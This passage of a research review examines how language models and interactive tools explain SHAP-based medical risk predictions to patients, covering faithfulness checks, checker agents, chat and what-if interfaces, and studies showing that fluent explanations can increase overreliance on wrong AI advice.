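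Dwiyanti and colleagues added definitions of E[f(X)] and f(x) to their guard prompt because ChatGPT sometimes confused the average prediction with the patient's own, particularly in waterfall plots. If it made this mistake for the older smoker, it would report a reassuring 10% risk instead of 30%. Developers could also replace the symbols with "baseline" and "this patient", and use software to check that the finished text contains the right percentage.

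Instructions alone don't guarantee a correct text. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) gave a small language model the four main factors behind a credit prediction, with their signs, and told it to describe how they changed the risk. In one case they checked, the text described three of the four factors as raising the risk, although they actually lowered it. A single case can't show how often this happens, but it supports their conclusion that developers need to check the text after the model writes it.

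### Checking the text against the table

*How good is my story?* describes an automatic check. A second language model reads the text without seeing the SHAP values and lists each feature's apparent rank, sign and value (the patient's own data, such as a blood pressure of 140, not the SHAP value). Ordinary software then compares the list with the original table and calculates the percentage of correct entries.

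Suppose the text for the older smoker is "Smoking raises the prediction most, and your age lowers it slightly." One of the two signs is right, so sign accuracy is 50%. The two features are in the wrong order, so both ranks are wrong and rank accuracy is zero.

To test the checker, the researchers had a language model write 60 texts from SHAP tables they had scrambled. The checker found errors in all 60. It also flagged 8 of 60 texts that team members had written by hand. Seven of those eight were wrong or ambiguous, so the checker raised one false alarm among 53 correct texts. But the scrambled tables probably produced several errors in each text, so this test doesn't show how well the checker would catch a single wrong sign.

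Four language models from 2024 got between 77% and 92% of signs right with a short prompt. A longer prompt that told them to focus on sign and rank raised this to between 96% and 99%, close to the human writers' 97%. Rank accuracy was lower, at 82% for the weakest model even with the longer prompt.

### When SHAP contradicts common sense

Those averages don't show a weakness that matters for patients. The same researchers reversed every sign in the SHAP tables, so that scoring goals, for example, seemed to reduce a football team's chance of an award. The language models should have reported the reversed signs, but they changed 15% to 31% of them back, depending on the model. In the student data, they most often changed back the sign for the number of classes a student had previously failed, where the reversed sign made least sense.

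Real SHAP tables can also contain unexpected signs. In the kidney simulation by Carriero and colleagues, being older lowered the predicted risk. A language model might write that age raised the risk, as most readers would expect. The text would then be wrong about the prediction and hide a clue that the predictive model had learned something strange.

When a language model does keep an odd sign, it may invent a reason for it. The researchers tried to detect unreasonable claims with perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. On its own, "Exercise is unhealthy" has almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy". But perplexity didn't rise consistently in texts written from the reversed tables, apparently because the models produced plausible wording even for nonsense. Somebody with medical knowledge still has to check the reasons, because false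 ones can sound convincing.

These errors may not affect all patients equally. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models explain unfavourable decisions about credit, jobs and education. Certain values in people's records led the models to make plausible but false statements. Some social groups had those values more often, so their explanations were less faithful. Using a more faithful language model removed the difference between groups.

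When the prompt disclosed attributes such as sex, age or race, the models also explained less to groups that have historically faced discrimination or negative stereotypes, or described their cases more negatively. Withholding the attributes mostly solved this, but that is harder in medicine. If a risk model uses age, a text that leaves it out can't fully explain the prediction.

### Pairing a writer with a checker

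*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) pairs a Narrator, which writes the text, with a Grader, which compares the text directly with the SHAP values and scores it for accuracy, completeness, fluency and conciseness. Both use GPT-4o. A complete text includes every feature in the explanation, with its value and direction. Fluency measures how closely the style matches a few human-written examples.

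The Grader's accuracy scores agreed with human judgements on 48 of 50 test texts, although it passed one of the 16 inaccurate ones. The team had adjusted the Grader's instructions using the same 50 texts, so it might do worse on new ones. An early version regularly missed wrong signs when the numbers were correct. A wrong sign could make a patient think smoking protects them.

Without examples, the Narrator scored 4 out of 4 for accuracy and 2.47 for fluency. With five handwritten examples, its fluency rose to 3.64 but its accuracy fell to 3.11. Some of the fall in accuracy may come from the Grader's mistakes. The Grader seems to have rejected descriptions such as "larger file size" because it had no information about typical sizes. It also failed a faithful sentence in which a mushroom's lack of odour made it more likely to be poisonous.

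Zytek and colleagues suggest hiding any text with a low score and showing the SHAP chart instead. That would protect patients from faulty text, but many can't read the chart. A fixed template would be a better substitute because its numbers and signs come straight from the table.

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) goes further by having the language model correct its mistakes. In the simplest system, one agent (a language model with a particular job) writes the text and another checks it. If the checker finds an error in a feature's rank, sign or value, the writer tries again. Other versions add a critic that explains how to correct each error, or an agent that looks for awkward wording.

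All versions started with the same 100 texts, each about four features, including 20 texts on diabetes and 20 on stroke. Thirty of the 100 were faulty, but this isn't a typical error rate because He and Martens deliberately chose the worst of four batches. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as both writer and checker, the simplest system left 6 faulty texts after one rewrite and 3 after two. The number of faulty health texts fell from 12 of 40 at the start to 1 at the end.

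The count of 3 depends on the checker, which also guided the rewriting. Some of the errors it flagged were false alarms, often because words such as "slightly" and "minor" didn't make the order of importance clear. When five different language models voted on what each text meant, only one faulty text remained. But He and Martens didn't look for errors that the checker had missed, so there could have been more.

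Longer explanations were harder to get right. In the version that used fixed rules to suggest corrections, GPT-5's final rank accuracy fell from 97% with four features to 83% with eight. This is a problem for patients who want to see every feature, as patients in the depression interviews generally did.

### Smooth text and accurate text

He and Martens also found that improving the wording could reduce accuracy. When they added the agent that looked for awkward wording, 25 or 28 of the 100 texts still had errors after two rewrites, depending on the type of critic. The agent would suggest, for example, putting all the positive factors together, which made the text flow better but obscured their order of importance. The loss of accuracy was mostly in rank. Sign accuracy still improved, from 96% to about 98%, although the agent sometimes suggested reversing a feature's direction to fit common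 sense.

Adding medical background creates a similar conflict, because it makes a text more useful but doesn't describe what the prediction model did. Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), in *NEURON*, built a system that explains predictions of death in hospital for intensive-care patients with acute heart failure. Its language model receives the SHAP results along with the patient's notes, medical terms and a list of clinical thresholds. Ordinary code writes the sections on the main factors and the patient's values, which reduces the room for error. The language model then combines all the evidence.

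NEURON's texts scored 0.807 on "human-aligned" criteria, compared with 0.558 for SHAP. No humans did the scoring. A second language model, gpt-oss:20b, rated 30 texts generated from the same patient data, so the result may not hold for other patients. The SHAP version wasn't a chart either, but a plain text rendering of the SHAP values. The overall scores are averages of four ratings:

| Criterion | SHAP text | NEURON text |
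|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| Plausibility | 0.707 | 0.852 |
| Usefulness | 0.502 | 0.823 |
| Sensemaking | 0.270 | 0.793 |

NEURON's advantage comes almost entirely from the language model rating it more plausible, useful and easy to make sense of. The model rated the two versions about equally faithful. Chandrasekaran and colleagues plan to ask clinicians to assess the system, but these results contain no evidence about what clinicians or patients understand.

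The NEURON texts also covered 94% of the contribution of SHAP's main drivers. To calculate this, the researchers add up the sizes of the SHAP values for the features that a text mentions, and divide by the total for all the main features:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\sum_{\text{mentioned}} |\phi_i|}{\sum_{\text{main features}} |\phi_i|}$$

A text about the older smoker that mentioned only age would have a coverage of 13/20, or 65%. One that mentioned both features but said smoking lowered the prediction would score 100%, because the formula counts mentions whether or not they are correct. NEURON averaged 72% on a stricter measure, which requires the feature's name, value and direction all to be right. The coverage figure also leaves out a group of abstract features that the predictive model used but that are hard to put into words.

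In an example from NEURON, the text links a patient's low oxygen level to probable fluid in the lungs. That may help a doctor, but SHAP shows only how the oxygen reading affected the prediction. The prompt forbids any mention of SHAP, and readers can't tell which parts of such a text describe the model and which come from medical knowledge or the patient's notes.

Keeping the two kinds of information apart would help. For the older smoker, one paragraph could begin "How the model reached 30%" and contain only the SHAP results. Another could begin "What doctors know about smoking" and give general medical facts from a checked source, with a note that the model didn't use them. Two paragraphs would read less smoothly than a single story, but the patient could see where each claim came from.

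The added information also needs checking. When NEURON used a small language model, some of its texts stated that a patient was receiving dobutamine and dopamine, two heart drugs, when the record showed neither. A larger model was more reliable but still sometimes added information that wasn't in any of the sources.

### Faithful text about a poor model

A faithful text can still mislead if the prediction is wrong. Given one patient who died and one who survived, NEURON's best predictive model ranked the one who died as higher risk 77% of the time, but it flagged only 18% of the patients who died. For the rest, a faithful text would have accurately explained how the model reached a wrong prediction. Fluent medical language could make that prediction more convincing.

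The checks treat the SHAP table as the correct answer, so none of them would catch a text that matches the table but misleads the patient. In the kidney simulation, such a text could name insulin as the largest contributor to a patient's prediction and give that patient a false reason to stop taking it.

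## Does asking questions or changing the inputs help?

Asking questions in ordinary language helps people find the right number in an explanation, and changing an input gives them numbers that a SHAP chart doesn't show. But people can easily mistake a change that lowers the prediction for one that would improve their health. In one large experiment, a fluent chat system made people much more likely to abandon a correct answer. Only one of the studies below recruited patients, and it had no comparison group.

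### From a question to a calculation

Suppose the older smoker asks an app, "What would the model predict if I didn't smoke?" A language model turns the question into a command to copy the patient's record, change "smoker" to "non-smoker" and run the prediction model again. The result is 20%, and software puts that number into a prepared sentence, such as "For a non-smoker of your age, the model predicts 20% instead of 30%."

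The patient then asks, "And if I were younger too?" To give the right prediction, 10%, the system has to keep the earlier change from smoker to non-smoker. If it drops that change, it will give 14%, the prediction for a younger smoker.

Some questions match more than one calculation. The answer to "How much does my smoking matter?" could be the SHAP value of 7 points or the 10-point drop from running the model again with smoking changed to non-smoking. Both are correct, but the patient sees only the one the software displays. No calculation answers "Will I be healthier if I quit?", because the model can't show what quitting does to the body.

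Slack, Krishna and colleagues built a system of this kind, described in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (2022). Its commands can change a feature's value, rank features or find groups of people for whom the model is often wrong. The system answers in prepared sentences, which limits the risk of invented numbers, but the language model can still choose the wrong command. On 190 test questions about diabetes, the best version produced exactly the right command 77% of the time.

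*Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) tested newer language models on 343 requests about a heart disease model. The best of them handled 90% correctly. When a request didn't specify a patient, some assumed patient 0 or 1 without saying so. Some also responded to questions about treatment or prognosis by running explanation calculations instead of declining, so a patient who asked which medicine to take might get a list of SHAP values.

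### Finding the right number

Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with a dashboard of charts and menus for explaining a diabetes model. The participants were 45 health workers, nearly all with no experience of machine learning. Every participant answered five multiple-choice questions with each tool, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for a particular person's prediction.

| Result | TalkToModel | Dashboard |
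|---|---|---|
| Questions attempted | 86.2% | 74.7% |
| Correct answers among those attempted | 91.8% | 66.1% |
| Median time per question | 76 seconds | 159 seconds |

People answered about 79% of the questions correctly with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard, counting the questions they gave up on as wrong. Nearly half of the health workers' mistakes with the dashboard came from two questions about the most important features for one person. To answer those, people had to open the right tab, select the right case and rank the features, all of which TalkToModel did for them.

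Barbu and colleagues saw the same problem in a much smaller study of five people with health backgrounds, who used a chat assistant and a dashboard that drew on the same SHAP values. With the chat assistant, four of the five correctly named the feature that contributed most to one patient's prediction. With the dashboard and a different patient, all five instead named the feature that mattered most to the model overall.

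These tests mostly asked people to find a fact about the model. Patients would benefit from not having to search for such facts, but someone could correctly report that smoking has a SHAP value of 7 and still think this means quitting would lower their risk by 7 points.

The chat assistant also caused a new confusion. When asked what kind of model made the heart disease predictions, one participant named the language model that ran the chat instead of the decision tree that made them. Barbu and colleagues had separated the two so that the language model never saw the results and couldn't alter them, but the participant couldn't see this in the chat.

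### Discussing the explanation

Other systems use a language model to write the answers. *Conversational Explanations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on 60 people who weren't AI experts. Participants saw explanations from three image classifiers, programs that name what is in a picture. The explanations highlighted the parts of the picture that mattered, and participants had to pick the classifier that would be most accurate on new pictures. They then spent about 15 minutes either chatting about an explanation or rereading it, and took the test again.

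| Activity between tests | SHAP, before and after | LIME, before and after | Average of four methods, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat with the team's system | 48% to 80% | 36% to 52% | 46% to 67% |
| Chat with an ordinary language model | 48% to 60% | 36% to 44% | 46% to 54% |
| Rereading | 44% to 48% | 36% to 32% | 45% to 47% |

Guessing would score 33%. The gain from the team's system is large and appeared with all four methods. But each SHAP or LIME figure comes from only five people, so the averages are more reliable. An earlier experiment, *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (2023), also found that comprehension improved with a chat in which human experts secretly wrote the answers.

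The team chose pictures for which the more accurate classifiers had more sensible-looking explanations, so the test may have rewarded participants for trusting the model with the most sensible reasons. A patient who does the same with a risk chart could trust a wrong prediction. The pictures also didn't require participants to convert log-odds or add up bars.

The conversations do show what people need to know. Of the 358 questions they asked, 168 were about the explanation on the screen, such as what the colours in SHAP meant. Another 87 were about basics that a chart can't answer, such as "What is a deep learning model?" Reviewers rated 30 of the system's answers and found about five in six factually correct.

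### When conversation persuades too well

A conversation can also make people rely too much on a model. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) asked 306 people to judge ten loan applications, first alone and then again after seeing an AI's advice. One group saw only the advice. The others could also explore explanations, including SHAP values and what-if results, through a dashboard, a scripted chat with buttons or an open-ended chat with a language model. A second scripted chat also drew attention to the reasons people had given for their first decision.

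| Version | Kept a correct answer when the AI was wrong | Switched to the AI's answer when it was right | Final accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 57% | 35% | 62% | 22 minutes |
| Dashboard | 29% | 50% | 65% | 34 minutes |
| Scripted chat | 23% | 60% | 67% | 52 minutes |
| Scripted chat about own reasons | 26% | 52% | 64% | 45 minutes |
| Language model | 11% | 48% | 63% | 62 minutes |

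With the language model, people almost always gave up a correct answer when the AI disagreed. All the explanations increased this overreliance compared with advice alone, but the language model increased it significantly more than the dashboard did. Good and bad changes of mind largely cancelled out, and the small differences in final accuracy weren't statistically significant. Every group would have done better by copying the AI, which was right 70% of the time.

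He and colleagues write in their abstract that conversation improved understanding, but they found no significant difference between the scripted chats and the dashboard. The language-model group did worse than the other groups that received explanations on an objective measure, which compared the three features each person had relied on with SHAP's ranking. This is a rough test of understanding, because someone could know what the model used and still prefer their own reasons.

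Patients usually have no initial answer of their own, so overreliance would look different for them. A patient might dismiss a symptom because the predicted risk is low, or accept a treatment because the chat made a high prediction sound certain.

### What would have to change?

With a what-if tool, people change an input themselves and see the new prediction. A counterfactual explanation works in the other direction: the user or developer chooses a result, and software searches for a small change that would produce it. In symbols, it looks for an altered case $x'$ that solves

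$$\min_{x'} D(x,x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \le t$$

Here $x$ is the patient, $D$ measures how far the altered case is from the patient, $f$ is the model's prediction and $t$ is the target. If the older smoker's target is 25%, two single changes work. The model would predict 20% if the patient were a non-smoker, and 14% if the patient were younger but still smoked.

Changing the inputs seems to suit patients because it is close to asking "What could I do?" Unlike with a SHAP chart, the patient doesn't have to interpret a baseline or add up bars, and the new figure, such as 20%, is a prediction the model really makes for someone with those inputs. In *GANterfactual*, medical non-experts found images altered to change an AI's decision more satisfying than LIME's highlighted areas.

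However, the search can change any input, including age. Bhattacharya, Stiglic and colleagues (2023), in *Directive Explanations for Monitoring the Risk of Diabetes Onset*, warn that an unrestricted search could recommend that a patient become 30 years younger. Their software therefore changes only features that people can influence and rules out extreme values. These limits can leave it with nothing to suggest. If the older smoker's target were 15%, not smoking wouldn't be enough, and the only remaining options would involve being younger.

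A possible change can still be useless or dangerous. *Stacked Ensemble Model With Explainable AI for Early Detection of Heart Disease* gives an example in which the prediction becomes "low risk" if a reading from the patient's heart tracing falls from 1.8 to 0.4 and LDL cholesterol falls by about 30 mg/dL. Patients can work on their cholesterol, but they can't directly change the tracing, which reflects how the heart is doing. In the kidney simulation by Carriero and colleagues, a filter for changeable features would still allow a suggestion to stop taking insulin.

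There may also be many valid answers. Either losing 6 kilograms or lowering blood pressure by 10 units might reach the target, and which is "nearest" depends on how the software compares kilograms with units of blood pressure. In a pilot with 20 online workers, *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) found that participants preferred the nearest option in only 64% of cases. A patient with a bad knee may well prefer a pill to a small increase in exercise.

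Bhattacharya and colleagues' software labels each suggestion as easy or difficult, and counts any change of up to 10% in a measurement as easy. It would therefore label losing 10 kilograms as easy for someone 1.70 metres tall with a body mass index of 35.

### How people use these tools

Bhattacharya and colleagues tested their dashboard online with 51 people who had diabetes and 45 health professionals. The dashboard showed a person's risk of developing diabetes and let users change values such as blood sugar. It also listed suggestions in plain words, such as exercising for 30 minutes a day.

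When the 51 people with diabetes were asked how a patient on the dashboard could reduce a high risk, 45 (88%) suggested correct actions. But 22 of them didn't justify their answers sufficiently, so fewer than half of the 51 gave both a correct action and an adequate reason. Among patients over 50, 58% didn't explain their suggestions well enough. All the professionals suggested correct actions, but 31% of them gave insufficient reasons.

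Nearly all the patients were positive about using the dashboard, and most said that seeing the risk change motivated them. The study can't show how much the dashboard helped, because the participants already knew the risk factors for diabetes, and anyone who has discussed the condition with a doctor could suggest exercise without it. The study also didn't follow participants to see whether they changed their habits.

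What-if tools can also give results that make no sense to users. In *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction*, 15 lay people, mostly with science or technology backgrounds, tried changing an example patient's data. Lowering the patient's weight sometimes raised the predicted diabetes risk. One participant wondered, "Is that true?" and planned to look it up. Part of the difficulty is that the tool kept cholesterol fixed when weight changed, although the two often change together. The model may therefore have been making predictions for combinations unlike any in its training data.

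Several participants wanted advice about food or exercise instead of a control for changing the weight input. A tool could estimate how a new diet affects weight, blood sugar and cholesterol together, but those estimates would have to come from medical research.

A house-price experiment in *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) gives little reason to expect counterfactuals alone to improve understanding. Its 236 participants were given either no explanation, a list of feature importances, a single counterfactual or a counterfactual with ranges. For a patient, a counterfactual with ranges might give "a blood pressure between 120 and 130" instead of "a blood pressure of 127". When they could see the AI's prediction, people given ranges estimated the true price better than those given no explanation, but single counterfactuals brought no significant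 improvement.

When participants later had to predict the AI's output, no kind of explanation helped significantly. Röber and colleagues found no significant difference between the three kinds of explanation, though they call ranges superior. People given ranges chose to rely on the AI more often. That helped in this task, because the AI was usually more accurate than they were, but it could do harm where the AI is wrong.

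People also draw conclusions that a counterfactual doesn't support. In *Explanation Navigator*, seven participants assumed that the features in the smallest change mattered most to the original prediction. The older smoker could make the same mistake after reading "If you didn't smoke, the prediction would be 20%", which mentions only smoking even though age has the larger SHAP value. When Haas and colleagues showed heart specialists and nurses a table with three alternative sets of blood values, six of the 15 interviewees at first read the rows as one patient's results over time.

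A counterfactual may also fail to answer what people want to know. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust* tested a symptom checker that told people their result would have been migraine if their scalp and jaw hadn't hurt. The researchers suggest this left people wondering why the pain they did have couldn't mean something else, such as a stroke.

### Time and knowing what to ask

In Slack and colleagues' study, conversation halved the time participants spent per question, but in the loan study people spent much longer with a chat than with the dashboard. Slack and colleagues gave participants the questions, so they only had to find answers. In the loan study, people had to view at least two explanations for every application, which accounts for some of the extra time.

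Patients would have to think of the questions themselves. The older smoker might never ask how often the model is wrong, and someone who believes that 7 points is the benefit of quitting has no reason to ask for the 20% figure. The woman with aphasia interviewed by Allaart and colleagues hadn't known what to ask even when staff were there to answer.

Suggested questions could help. Barbu and colleagues' assistant offers them during the conversation, and all three participants interviewed afterwards wanted chat and charts in one tool. The older smoker could have one button labelled "What does the model predict for a non-smoker my age?" and another labelled "How often is this model wrong?" Each would run a fixed calculation, so the patient would get an answer in seconds and the language model couldn't pick the wrong command. None of these studies tested such buttons with patients.

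## Do clearer explanations lead to better decisions?

Clearer explanations don't reliably lead to better decisions. Fluent text makes people more likely to follow a model's answer, which helps them when the answer is right and harms them when it is wrong. In a test with 623 members of the public, people still benefited on average because the AI was right five times out of six. There is less evidence on SHAP charts, and it is less consistent. None of the studies below followed patients making real decisions about their own care.

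### A clear text about a wrong prediction

People may find an explanation clear, understand it, trust the model to the right degree, and decide well, but these are four separate results. Comprehension tests have shown that people can find an explanation clear without understanding it. Even people who understand it fully can still decide badly.

Suppose the model predicts a 30% risk for the older smoker, but only 15% of people like this patient have the disease. A doctor offers a drug with unpleasant side effects, which the patient would accept if the risk of disease were 30% but not if it were 15%. The patient reads an explanation of the SHAP values, finds it clear, and could answer any question about it. The reasons sound sensible, so the patient stops doubting the 30% and takes the drug. Given only the number, the patient might have asked for a second opinion.

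Overreliance means following a model's output when it is wrong. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts an AI diagnosis without checking it against the patient's symptoms. Trust calibration means matching trust to how well the model performs, which can require trusting it less as well as more.

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, describe how explanations upset this match. They suggest that readers give advice extra weight when its explanation is convincing:

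$$\psi(e) = \exp(\lambda\, q(e))$$

Here $e$ is the explanation, $q(e)$ is how convincing it is, $\lambda$ is how strongly the reader responds to that, and $\psi$ is the extra weight. Suppose someone is undecided between two treatments, and the AI picks the right one 73% of the time. The advice alone should make them 73% sure, which is odds of 2.7 to 1. In a simplified version of the model, an explanation that doubles the weight raises the odds to 5.4 to 1, making the person 84% sure. Language models write equally convincing reasons for right and wrong answers, so readers become more confident in both. The added confidence would be reasonable if convincing explanations came mainly with correct advice.

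A clear explanation may also make little difference. *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction* cites a study in which people noticed and remembered information about their risk to some extent, but the information had little effect on how they perceived that risk.

### Persuasive text about skin pictures

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. After a short lesson, each person judged 12 pictures. The AI was right about 10 and wrong about two.

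One group saw only the AI's prediction and a confidence score. The others saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the AI, similar pictures with the same diagnosis, or a short text by the language model GPT-4V. Before seeing the AI's answers, people were right 69.7% of the time on average. The table shows how much their accuracy changed afterward, in percentage points.

| Help from the AI | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All pictures |
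|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence score | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar pictures | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The text caused only part of the 21-point loss. People lost 14.6 points when the AI was wrong and gave no explanation, and 6.5 points more when it gave a text explanation. When the AI was right, people gained 4.8 points more with text than without an explanation.

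The average result depends on how often the AI is right. If $a$ is the share of correct predictions, the average change with text is:

$$13.4\,a - 21.1\,(1-a)$$

With 10 correct predictions out of 12, this gives the 7.7 points in the table. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate AI, text would do more harm than good below about 61% accuracy. At the experiment's accuracy, adding text to the bare prediction would produce about 40 more correct answers per 1,000 pictures where the AI was right, and 11 fewer where it was wrong.

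After adjustment for age, gender and other characteristics, these differences between text and the bare prediction were 5.1 points when the AI was right and 6.2 when it was wrong, and either could have been due to chance. The evidence is stronger for the two combined, a swing of about 11 points. If text had no effect, a swing at least this large would occur about 3% of the time.

Nearly all the benefit of AI help came from fewer false alarms about harmless moles. People's accuracy on melanomas hardly changed.

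GPT-4V's instructions partly explain why the texts were persuasive. It received the AI's diagnosis, right or wrong, and had to give reasons for it. For a harmless mole that the AI had called melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a real warning sign, and a lay person could easily look again and see it. GPT-4V also had to list only criteria it was certain of, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge may have made the tone more confident. A more hesitant text might do less harm, but they didn't test one.

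People also had trouble telling good explanations from bad ones. Even when dermatologists had rated the explanations poor, correct advice helped people around 10 points more with text than with heat maps or similar pictures. Zewe writes in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), text also seemed the most convincing format for people with no experience of AI, whether or not the AI was right.

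### Does medical training protect people?

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care doctors the harder task of naming the skin disease in a picture from a long list of possibilities. Without help, their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time, and AI advice raised this by 21.5 points. The gain was largest with the prediction alone (25.8 points) and smallest with text (17.7 points), though this difference could have been due to chance. Wrong advice barely changed the doctors' accuracy.

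The researchers plausibly conclude that expertise protects doctors from bad advice, but people who were right 11.5% of the time had little accuracy to lose and could not have fallen by 21 points. A comparison with 320 medical students is fairer because they did the same task. The students relied on the AI more than the doctors did, whether it was right or wrong.

Other studies have had mixed results. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), written explanations led to overreliance on the AI among 85 doctors and medical students reading chest X-rays. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, adding explanations to the AI's predictions raised the average accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% to 82.7%, although 20 of them did worse.

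Greater trust can improve some decisions and worsen others. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists who trusted the AI system more made better use of its correct advice but were worse at resisting its wrong advice. Higher trust in a patient survey after an explanation is therefore not evidence of better decisions.

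### Warning people about the model's limits

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested whether a better introduction helps people trust an AI to the right degree. They showed 418 UK adults 15 skin pictures each. Every picture came with a melanoma score, a heat map and a reliability score, which was low when the picture was unlike those the AI had learned from.

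There were five introductions. One gave no examples, one gave two confident predictions, one gave two unconfident predictions, and two gave one of each. One of those last two also disclosed that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the prediction, even though the patient's skin was the same.

Only this disclosure reliably affected people's case-by-case trust, which increased. On a scale from 0 to 100, average trust was about 73 with the disclosure and 67 in the group without examples. People who knew about the weakness also estimated the AI's accuracy about 6 points higher. Perhaps candour made the system seem more trustworthy, but the study didn't test why. A hospital that adds a similar warning to make patients more cautious could instead make them more trusting.

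It is less clear whether the disclosure improved calibration. Ventura and colleagues compared trust with six measures of the AI's performance. The gap differed between these two groups on three of them, but the main text doesn't state which group's trust was closer to performance. In all five groups, average trust did not differ significantly from the accuracy of the predictions people had seen. But a matching average doesn't show that people could tell which predictions to doubt. Someone who gives every prediction 70 out of 100 has the right average for an AI that is right 70% of the time.

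Participants' trust didn't become steadily better matched to performance over the 15 cases. This isn't surprising, because they never learned the correct diagnoses. Similarly, a patient given a ten-year risk prediction can't check it against the outcome when deciding how much to trust it.

The set of pictures people saw accounted for about 31% of the variation in the gap between trust and performance, and the introduction for only about 3%. Ventura and colleagues take this as a sign that people noticed how good the predictions were. But part of the 31% arises because the AI was more accurate on some sets than others, so the gap would have varied even if everyone had given the same ratings. The set accounted for about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

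Participants only rated the AI's predictions and made no diagnoses, so this study can't show whether anyone would have decided better.

### How far do these results apply to SHAP?

Both skin studies used pictures, and neither used SHAP. Lay people could form their own opinion of a mole, but patients usually have no estimate of their risk to compare with a wrong prediction. Errors are also harder to spot in a risk prediction than in a melanoma diagnosis, which is either right or wrong. A patient given a 30% risk may stay healthy even if the prediction was accurate.

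The main result probably carries over to written explanations. Khanna and colleagues tested 257 medical students in China on written cases that included ages, medical histories and laboratory results. The students chose among five drugs and then saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, which was right 73% of the time. Some students also saw the reasons given for the advice. One of these explanations compared a patient's triglycerides, a type of blood fat, with the recommended level, much as ContextualSHAP's text did for a liver enzyme.

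Compared with advice alone, explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong. These effects are close to those of adding text to the prediction in the skin study (4.8 and 6.5 points), so text can persuade people without a picture. Still, the explanations didn't come from SHAP values, and medical students know far more than most patients.

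The harm is sometimes less clear. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), text explanations made people more willing to follow the AI but no better at spotting its mistakes. The share who followed correct advice rose from 69.9% to 74.6%, while the share who overruled wrong advice went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

Charts and lists of important features often have weaker effects. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors chose doses of two drugs for patients. Seeing which features had affected the AI's suggestion influenced their doses no more than seeing the suggestion alone. The explanations' influence on the doctors was also unrelated to how useful the doctors said they were. A pilot study, *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*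 (2022), measured overreliance at 62.0% without an explanation and 62.5% with one based on features.

Explanations can also make decisions worse. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020), feature attributions gave people little help and sometimes led to worse decisions. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which non-experts working with tables of data did worse with AI advice and highlighted features than with no AI.

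In the loan study by He and colleagues, people were more likely to abandon a correct answer when they saw a dashboard with SHAP values than when they saw only the AI's advice. This is the strongest warning about SHAP, but the dashboard also included other explanations, so SHAP may not be responsible for the whole difference. There is little comparable evidence from medicine. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust*, a systematic review, found only three studies that used explanations of tabular data, and in two of them the researchers warned of too little or too much trust.

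Perhaps some charts have little influence because people find them hard to use. If so, redrawing a SHAP chart or adding text could make it more persuasive as well as easier to read. Researchers who test a new design should therefore include some wrong predictions, to check whether the design makes people more likely to accept them.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Making people commit to their own answer first may reduce overreliance. Ventura and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which it did, and Zewe's account of the skin study suggests it too.

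The skin study gives this idea only weak support. Some participants saw the AI's answer together with the picture, then reconsidered their decision with the answer hidden. Xu and colleagues write in their abstract that seeing the AI's answer first led to worse outcomes when it was wrong. But overall final accuracy was almost the same in both orders, differing by 0.5 points for lay people and 2 points for doctors. The order may have affected how many people were right only when the AI was right. When the AI's answer came first, this share was 8.4 points higher on average among lay people and 19 points higher among doctors who saw text. Neither difference was statistically significant, and each lay person's classification depended on just two wrong predictions.

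Having people answer on their own first also didn't prevent the 21-point loss. That figure apparently comes only from people who did so, because the others never answered without the AI. Everyone in the loan study also answered on their own first, and many still gave up correct answers.

Patients with no estimate of their own to commit to could instead decide beforehand what they would do at different levels of risk. The older smoker might decide to take the drug only if the risk is above 25%, before a persuasive text makes the decision seem obvious. None of these studies tested this approach, and it wouldn't protect the patient if the predicted risk of 30% were wrong.

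### Showing uncertainty

Xu and colleagues recommend showing how uncertain the AI is in each case. Khanna and colleagues tested a version of this by giving some students probabilities, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another, instead of a single recommendation. When the AI was wrong, adding an explanation lowered accuracy by 6.6 points among students who saw probabilities and by 3.1 points among those who saw a single recommendation. Khanna and colleagues suggest that the probabilities made students unsure and the explanation then removed their doubts.

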